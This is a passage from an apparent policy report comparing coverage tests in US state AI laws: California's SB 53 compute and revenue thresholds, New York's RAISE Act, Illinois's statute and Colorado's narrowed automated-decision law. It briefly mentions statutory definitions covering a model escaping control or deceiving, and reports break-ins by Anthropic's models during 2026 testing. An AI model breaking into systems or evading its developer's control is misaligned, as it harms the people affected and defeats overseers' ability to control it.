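| What the threshold measures | The group's example | When a developer knows the figure | Main difficulty |
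|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time | Small firms can build risky models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | It is a weak guide to risk and soon goes out of date |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers may not know who uses an open model |

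The group advised legislatures to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount, while one that worries about cyberattacks can use tests of a model's hacking ability. Legislatures also have to consider when developers will know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer cannot take precautions with its training data, for example, if it only learns after release that the law applies.

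Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may all decide that it does not. The group cited an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning. California's inventory of high-risk systems may be another example, since state agencies reported having none. Self-classification is a bigger problem for use-based laws than for compute thresholds, because thousands of employers have to classify their own software and no cloud provider has a record of how they use it.

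Impact thresholds come closest to what Newsom wrote in his veto message. The group pointed out that a model's impact depends on how it is used as well as how many people use it, and mentioned employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice. It called thresholds based on impact or on tests of risk "promising", but thought both needed more work before a law could rely on them.

The group was more critical of the other two measures, company size and compute. It advised against ordinary measures of company size because DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had fewer employees than many less important businesses. Such measures might also cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI. The group thought that a law should not use compute alone. If legislators used it at all, it would probably work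 best as a cheap first filter, and they should be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

In comments on the draft, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that a threshold combining compute with other measures was better than one based on the developer. It also wanted definitions that officials could update quickly, because any fixed number would become obsolete.

### From the report to SB 53

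Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, with a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, the developer would instead have to explain how it assessed and managed the risk.

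At that stage the compute threshold was the only test. The committee added a second one, annual revenue of $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The Legislature later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

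The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), uses three definitions to determine who is covered. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

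| Part of the test | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Cost of that compute | More than $100 million | No test |
| Developer's later training of its own model | Not clearly counted | Counts towards the 10^26 |
| Another company's fine-tuning | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if it cost over $10 million | Probably no new developer unless that company itself used more than 10^26 |
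| Developer's revenue | No test | More than $500 million for most duties |
| Who can change the figures | A state agency, except for the dollar amounts | The Legislature |
| Where or how people use the model | No test | No test |

### What counts towards the compute figure

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...". Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, to teach models to reason at length before answering.

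Suppose a lab trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Under SB 53 the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. Under SB 1047 the lab could have argued that the model wasn't covered, because the first stage was below the threshold and the fine-tuning rules applied only to models that were already covered. The difference matters more now than in 2024 because labs have moved a good deal of their effort into the later stages.

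The law still does not count inference compute. It also does not mention distillation, so a distilled copy of a covered model can stay below the threshold. The expert group had warned that distillation and synthetic data would make total compute hard to calculate.

If a start-up downloads a published frontier model and fine-tunes it, the altered copy may count as a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original training run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The start-up used only a little, so it seems to have no duties under the law. SB 53 also has no category for derivatives, so it avoids the drafting gap that made SB 1047 unclear about cheap fine-tuning. The original lab has to manage the risk that its own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will contribute to a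 catastrophe, and publishing the weights is a form of deployment.

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect because it has no cost test. At $1 per chip-hour, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples costs about $70 million to train. SB 1047 would not have covered it at that price, but SB 53 does. SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 whatever the compute costs, so more developers will pass it each year as chips get cheaper.

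SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 because it covers only foundation models. SB 1047 would have covered a weather model trained with 10^26 operations, or a very large model that only designs proteins, but SB 53 does not. Newsom had warned specifically about specialised models, but the law he signed excludes them at any size.

### The revenue test

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light for a company that can afford to train such a model.

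Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The framework must cover risks from the internal use of their models, and developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

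Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with danger. A new lab might raise $3 billion from investors, earn $40 million a year, and train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have applied all of its developer duties to that lab. SB 53 treats the lab as a small company until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, even if its model is the most capable in the world. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales would have the full duties under SB 53 as soon as it started training its first frontier model.

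The expert group had warned about both kinds of mistake when it advised against ordinary measures of company size. But SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that have passed the compute threshold, so the carmaker has no duties if it only uses AI or trains small models. The group also accepted that revenue was a suitable measure if the aim was to protect start-ups, which is the reason the committee gave. The lab with rich investors is the harder case, and the law provides no good way to handle it.

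In SB 53's findings, the Legislature wrote that the law should track the most advanced systems without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that models from such companies might one day pose a serious catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for leaving out small models, but he accepted the same omission in SB 53.

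The July version of SB 53 would have made updates easier by letting the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The attorney general would have considered whether developers could tell in advance that they were covered, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify it, which are essentially the expert group's three practical criteria. The final law dropped this power. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Department of Technology will instead recommend updates every year, which leaves any change to the Legislature. Newsom wrote in his veto message for SB 1047 that adaptability was critical, but that bill was more adaptable than SB 53.

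### Narrower harms

SB 53's duties address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or engaged in conduct without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

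These harms determine what a covered developer has to consider but, as in SB 1047, not which models the law covers. SB 53 treats cyberattacks very differently from SB 1047, which counted attacks on infrastructure in which a model gave a human precise instructions. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if nobody was meaningfully supervising the model. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the damage may fall outside the definition, even if it costs several billion dollars. The July version had included assisting in a cyberattack.

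SB 53's incident-reporting requirement is narrower still. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deception by a model if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing in 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the company found no attempt at concealment. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report on them, even for models above the compute threshold.

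### Newsom's reasons for signing

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), the governor credited the experts with "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He wrote that SB 53 built on their work and would help the state respond to safety incidents. He also presented it as a blueprint for others while there was no comprehensive federal policy, and asked the Legislature to align it with federal standards if Congress adopted any. The law already lets the state accept incident reports made under suitable federal rules.

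Newsom did not mention high-risk environments, critical decisions or sensitive data, the three factors he had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring, and he did not explain why a compute threshold had become acceptable. SB 53's coverage test does not refer to any of the three factors either. Deployment affects when some duties begin, since a developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model, but the law can cover a model that is never released.

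Newsom's request for evidence influenced the new law much more than his complaint about deployment did. The law's findings cite the report he had commissioned. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law in the governor's press release as a step towards their principle of "trust but verify".

The report does not fully explain the change. It gave compute thresholds only limited support and advised against using one alone, yet SB 53 covers small frontier developers based on compute alone. The two bills differ more obviously in their requirements, since SB 53 does not ban release or require developers to be able to shut their models down. A governor who feared that SB 1047 would drive companies away could sign SB 53 without having changed his mind about coverage tests.

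### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started closer to SB 1047. An early version published by the State Senate covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would set broad duties for large models "without adequate specificity", but she was not objecting to the choice to regulate models. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

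The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replace the whole article with a close copy of SB 53. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer are nearly identical, including the $500 million revenue test. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and colleges. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

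The new text omits the distillation provision, which would have been difficult to enforce because a regulator would have had to prove which model's outputs a developer had trained on. But the provision was the only part of any of these tests that addressed cheap copies of leading models, of the kind Moonshot allegedly made.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the revenue figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027,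 though many of its duties start in 2028.

Illinois differs mainly in its requirements for the companies it covers. It is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed text, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. California's Assembly committee had proposed yearly audits from 2030, but SB 53 as enacted does not require them.

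The Illinois text also encourages developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. This doesn't change which developers the law covers, but it might give the state some information about the smaller models that all three laws leave out. None of the three laws bases a developer's coverage on deployment in a high-risk setting.

### Covering companies instead of models

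Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto of SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to individual models or uses. A law could identify these companies by, for example, their annual spending on AI research and development. The revenue test in the state laws goes part of the way towards this approach.

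A company-based rule makes sense because many important precautions are not specific to one model. A lab protects the weights of all its models with the same security staff and servers. It also sets company-wide rules on who may use an unfinished model and what happens to an employee who reports a danger. A law that covers the company also does not have to settle whether a fine-tuned version is a new model, or how to count the compute behind synthetic data.

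A rule based on a company's research spending also covers strong models that take relatively little compute to train. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right and includes all the training that SB 53 counts, GPT-5 falls below the law's compute threshold. A rule for companies that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would have covered it. Spending on experiments that improve a lab's methods would also count towards that amount.

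The expert group's objections to company-based thresholds apply only partly to one based on AI research spending. The group warned against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and research spending is not such a measure. A retailer with a huge workforce and a few chatbots would fall below the threshold, while a lab with rich investors and little revenue would probably exceed it. Spending may be harder to verify than revenue, because companies have some discretion over what they call AI research.

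The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it would miss a dangerous model built on a small budget, for the same reason that a compute threshold does. It would suit risks that come from the leading labs, such as theft of their weights or harm during internal testing. It does little to address Newsom's concern about smaller models, and like SB 53, it has little to do with deployment.

### Newsom and rules on automated decisions

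The other half of the test is how Newsom handled use-based rules. AB 2930 failed in the Legislature in 2024 and never reached him, but the following year lawmakers sent him SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have regulated employers' use of automated systems in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that the bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and from using it to infer a worker's religion or other protected characteristics.

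Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill failed to address misuse directly. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he found its restrictions on employers "overly broad" and believed forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency already partly covered the subject.

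Newsom's complaint that SB 7 covered innocuous tools closely resembles his 2024 objection that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He gave that objection as a reason to consider how people deploy AI. SB 7 regulated a specific use, software that employers used in decisions about people's jobs. That is surely what he had meant by critical decision-making, but he still thought the bill covered too much.

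Newsom's dealings with the privacy agency cast doubt on one way to reconcile his two vetoes, which is that he wanted use-based rules but preferred to leave them to the agency. In April 2025 he had written to the agency urging it to narrow its draft rules on automated decisions, because he feared unintended consequences and high costs for the state's technology industry. The final rules were considerably narrower than the early drafts, though his letter may not have decided the matter, since the agency's board had already begun to discuss cuts.

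Businesses must comply with California's final rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, lending and health care, so California will have a use-based coverage test of its own. But they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's 2024 law covered an employer whose recruiter read résumés with an AI score at the top of each, because the score could have changed her shortlist. Under California's rules, the same employer can avoid coverage if the recruiter understands the scores, reviews them along with other relevant information, and has the authority to overrule them. The rules do cover an employer that lets the software reject applicants by itself.

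SB 53 and the narrowed privacy rules both place limited burdens on business. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very large companies, most of which already published something like the framework it requires. SB 7, by contrast, would have required employers across the state to provide notices. This pattern fits the preference for "surgical" laws that Newsom expressed shortly before he vetoed SB 1047. That preference explains his record better than a preference for regulating uses over models.

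McNerney's later bill, SB 947, is narrower and concentrates on firing and discipline. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) announced in August 2026 that lawmakers had passed it. The bill would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers, and would require a person to verify the decision when software assisted with it. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) adds that workers could find out whether an employer had used AI to discipline or fire them, and could ask to see the data behind the decision.

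## How Colorado narrowed its test in 2026

Colorado repealed SB 24-205 before any employer or lender had to comply with its main duties. The replacement, SB 26-189, still bases coverage on what people use a system for. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) called it narrower than the old law but broader than California's rules on automated decisions. That comparison is right overall, but Colorado cut the duties much more than the coverage test, and in a few places the new test covers more than the old one.

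### Why legislators replaced the law

The legislature postponed the main duties of SB 24-205 from February to 30 June 2026. Businesses continued to complain about the law's breadth and cost. According to *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, many in the technology industry feared that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Taft describes SB 26-189 as the result of several years of negotiations between these critics and groups that wanted more regulation, particularly to protect consumers.

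A legislature can address a law's breadth by covering fewer systems, and its cost by requiring less of the companies it covers. One bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have kept the 2024 law but narrowed its coverage somewhat by excluding developers of open-weight systems from the definition of a developer. It would also have limited "algorithmic discrimination" to violations of existing anti-discrimination law. SB 26-189 relies more on reducing what covered companies must do.

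The federal government was also pressing states not to regulate AI too heavily. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes an executive order that gave the Secretary of Commerce until 11 March 2026 to identify state AI laws the administration considered burdensome. The Justice Department could then take legal action against those laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the same deadline to explain when federal law might override state laws. The order exempted child safety protections, but this exemption didn't cover Colorado's law, which dealt with jobs and loans.

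In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged SB 24-205 in federal court. On 27 April a court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement while litigation continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Such an order does not decide whether a law is valid, so it offers little guidance on whether states may regulate AI by use. Polis signed the replacement seventeen days after the order. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's pending case might delay the new law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

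The court order probably affected the timing more than the content. Senate President James Coleman, one of the sponsors, said the bill "reflects years of work", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Titone and Rutinel, who had sponsored the 2024 law in the House, added their names to its replacement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) suggests that the FTC wanted the state to go further.

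### What the new law covers

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company has to work out whether its software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), whether it bears on a consequential decision, and whether its output "materially influences" that decision. The law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

ADMT is any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The 2024 law probably did not cover simple hand-written rules, but the new definition seems to include software that applies a landlord's minimum-income rule to tenants' applications. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to confirm that tools applying preset human criteria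 were not covered, which suggests that the text does not make this clear.

The personal data requirement excludes little, since it is hard to decide whether to hire or insure someone without information about them. Any personal data satisfies the requirement, so the test still does not depend on the "sensitive data" that Newsom mentioned in his veto message.

Legislators cut the list of areas from eight to seven by dropping legal services. Employment now counts only if the job creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so an app that selects independent contractors may fall outside the law. Any material effect on prices used to be enough, but a price difference now counts only if it is likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter access. A slightly higher interest rate might not meet that test.

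The requirement to "materially influence" a decision replaces the 2024 "substantial factor" test. Under the 2024 test, it was enough that an output could have altered the outcome. Now the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must actually affect the outcome. A recruiter who sees AI scores but picks the same shortlist she would have picked without them can argue that the scores did not affect the outcome. The state could answer that the act lists ranking and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome.

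| Part of the test | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer how to generate outputs | Technology that computes outputs about people from personal data |
| Link to the decision | Assists, and could alter the outcome | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome |
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Prices and terms | Any material effect | Differences likely to limit or fundamentally alter access |
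| People protected | Colorado residents | Also others whom a business assesses for opportunities in Colorado |
| Listed everyday software | Excluded unless it was a substantial factor | Excluded outright |
| Small deployers | Relief from some duties | No special treatment |

The old law did not cover a Wyoming resident who applies for a job in Denver, but the new one probably does. Some doubt remains because the definition of a consumer separately mentions job applicants who are Colorado residents.

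The exclusions remove more from the law's scope than they did in 2024. The definition of ADMT now excludes calculators, databases and spam filters outright, along with tools used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review of administrative processing. The act also takes advertising, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and "system reliability" out of the definition of a consequential decision. The system reliability exclusion might well cover the small model that balances an electric grid, even at a city-owned utility. Health care decisions can still be consequential, but the act mostly exempts hospitals and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, except as employers.

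A separate law, the Chatbot Safety Act, now covers public chatbots. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must tell users that they are talking to AI, estimate their ages and prepare for conversations about suicide. The act regulates a type of product, regardless of its training compute or whether it helps make decisions about users.

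### The résumé-ranking tool again

Suppose the Denver logistics company from the earlier example uses its vendor's tool to rank 300 applicants, and the recruiter reads only the top 30 résumés. The ranking has removed 270 people from consideration, so it materially influences the decision under any interpretation. The law still covers both the company and its vendor, but it requires much less of them.

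Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists what the legislature dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. The vendor must still tell the employer about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how a person should monitor it and review its outputs. The vendor must also report material updates.

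The employer must give notice before it uses the tool, but a prominent notice on its careers page is enough. Within 30 days of deciding, it must send each rejected applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. An applicant can ask how to correct wrong personal data, but not the score. She can also ask for a trained person with the power to change the decision to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the 2024 law, the limit on reconsideration was mainly technical feasibility. An employer facing 270 requests may now be able to justify refusing some because of the cost.

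The law no longer requires either company to investigate whether the tool is fair. If the tool marks applicants down for career gaps and so rejects more women, the employer may still be breaking the state's anti-discrimination law. But an applicant sees only her own rejection, and nobody has to do the yearly assessment that might have revealed the pattern. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) calls the old law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act" and the new one the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act", names that describe the change fairly well.

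The remaining duties could still be demanding. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an employer to give the principal reasons for a rejection and disclose any score behind it. An employer that could not explain those reasons accurately would be breaking the law. If a large language model ranked an applicant 140th and nobody could tell why, the employer might have to stop using it to rank applicants, and the explanation requirement would then achieve some of what the duty of care was meant to achieve.

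### General-purpose models and the division of fault

The 2024 law left it unclear whether an AI lab acquired duties when an employer used its chatbot to rank applicants. The new law mostly settles the question in the lab's favour. A developer owes documentation for a use only if it marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology for that use. A lab that sells general access and never mentions hiring seems to owe the employer nothing. Learning that the employer uses the chatbot for hiring would not change this unless that use was consistent with the uses the lab had intended and contracted for.

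If a vendor builds a hiring product on a lab's model, the lab is a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the model as a component for such a product. The lab is not a developer if the vendor used the model without the lab's actual knowledge. The August draft rules would require vendors that build on another company's covered technology to collect that company's documents and pass them on. The draft gives the example of an application built on other companies' language models. But a lab that never offered its model for such products had no duty to write the documents, so the vendor may have nothing to collect.

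Employers get no comparable protection. The act excludes a chatbot from ADMT only if its policy prohibits use in consequential decisions and no "person" intends to use it for one. An employer that tells a chatbot to rank résumés is presumably such a person, even if the lab's policy prohibits it. A ten-person firm that does this has the same duties to its applicants as the logistics company, because Colorado removed the relief for small employers along with the duties it lifted.

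SB 26-189 also divides the fault when a covered system contributes to unlawful discrimination. If rejected applicants win $100,000 and a court finds the vendor 70 per cent at fault because of how its tool scored career gaps, the vendor's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000. Existing law may sometimes let the applicants collect the full amount from either. As Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains, the act voids contract terms that shield a company from liability for its own violations, so the vendor cannot use such a term to pass its share to the employer, though it can buy insurance.

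A developer is liable under this provision only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer violates a lab's terms by using its general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer probably bears the fault alone. That is reasonable, since the lab could have prevented the misuse only by monitoring its customers closely. But it also gives labs a reason to avoid mentioning hiring as a use, which leaves employers with the least documentation for tools that nobody tested for hiring.

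### The dispute over "materially influence"

The act allows but does not require the attorney general to clarify "materially influence." In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two standards, which differ mainly in which factors they treat as de minimis, or too small to matter.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. A factor isn't de minimis just because others matter more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if independent evidence played a significantly larger role. The 2024 law used "substantial factor" in a much broader sense.

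Both standards presume material influence if a score or recommendation concerns the individual, the decision is consistent with it, and the decision-maker either sees it or someone uses it to screen what she sees. The employer can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it might show that the recruiter recorded her own judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it can show that she understood the job, had the authority to decide, and independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. This is close to California's test, under which the rules don't apply to the employer if an informed reviewer has real authority.

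| How the recruiter uses the ranking | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone outside the top thirty | Covered | Covered |
| She reads only the top thirty résumés | Covered | Covered |
| She reads all 300 with the scores in view, and her choices match them | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| She records her choices and then looks at the scores | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

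Many employers may work the way the third row describes, so the state's choice of standard matters a good deal. Industry groups had asked for a high threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted a presumption that general-purpose tools do not trigger the act if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. NetChoice argued that the term should require "substantial, actual reliance".

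The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw. The Chamber supported that choice but wanted to remove the condition that the decision be consistent with the output. It argued that the condition treats correlation as causation and penalises accurate tools, since a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree.

The Chamber is right that agreement is weak evidence. If the recruiter and the tool each picked thirty of the 300 applicants independently and at random, they would still agree on an average of 246 people, with both rejecting 243 and both picking three. But the presumption also requires that the recruiter saw the tool's output or that someone used it to screen what she saw, and the employer can rebut the presumption. It makes sense to ask the employer for proof because it knows how its recruiter worked and can keep records, while a rejected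 applicant has no way of finding out.

Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. In July EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking the department to close loopholes in the act. In October the three groups called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams repeated the concern at the hearing on 26 October. Standard 2 is open to this kind of objection because an employer could have a recruiter skim every résumé after seeing the scores, call that an independent review, and tell applicants nothing. The attorney general would then have to show that the review was a formality.

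Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the same hearing complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, but does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The act sets its effective date without requiring that the rules be finished first, although Davis Polk's lawyers thought the law would take effect only if they were finished in time.

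### A flaw in use-based rules or in one broad law

The repeal can be read as a warning about use-based regulation in general. Such a law covers ordinary businesses across a state and gives many of them a reason to oppose it, whereas the main duties of SB 53 fall on a handful of large companies. It also depends on how far a machine influenced a human decision, which nobody can measure. Colorado's drafters began with "key factor" in April 2024, changed it to "substantial factor" and then to "non-de minimis factor", and by October 2026 were using "substantial factor" to explain "non-de minimis factor". A lab can calculate whether it has crossed a compute threshold, although the threshold may be a poor guide to danger.

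The other reading is that Colorado attached too many duties to a sound idea. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes roughly this view, describing a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That exaggerates the change, because the 2024 law was already about outcomes for applicants and borrowers. But legislators could have abandoned use-based coverage, and they kept it and extended it to simpler software. They removed the programmes and assessments, which a coverage test does not need. California did something similar with its model-based law when it kept SB 1047's compute threshold in SB 53 and dropped the ban on risky releases.

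The second reading explains the repeal better, especially since the federal pressure targeted burdensome state AI laws in general. But influence is hard to measure, and this will remain a problem for any law covering decisions that humans and software make together. A state could avoid the problem by covering only fully automated decisions, but then an employer could escape the law by adding a recruiter who approves whatever the software suggests.

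Neither law's main duties have applied to anyone yet, so there is no experience to settle the matter. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on how often companies got a chance to correct violations first. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, so a low number of cases may be due more to the budget than to employers' behaviour.
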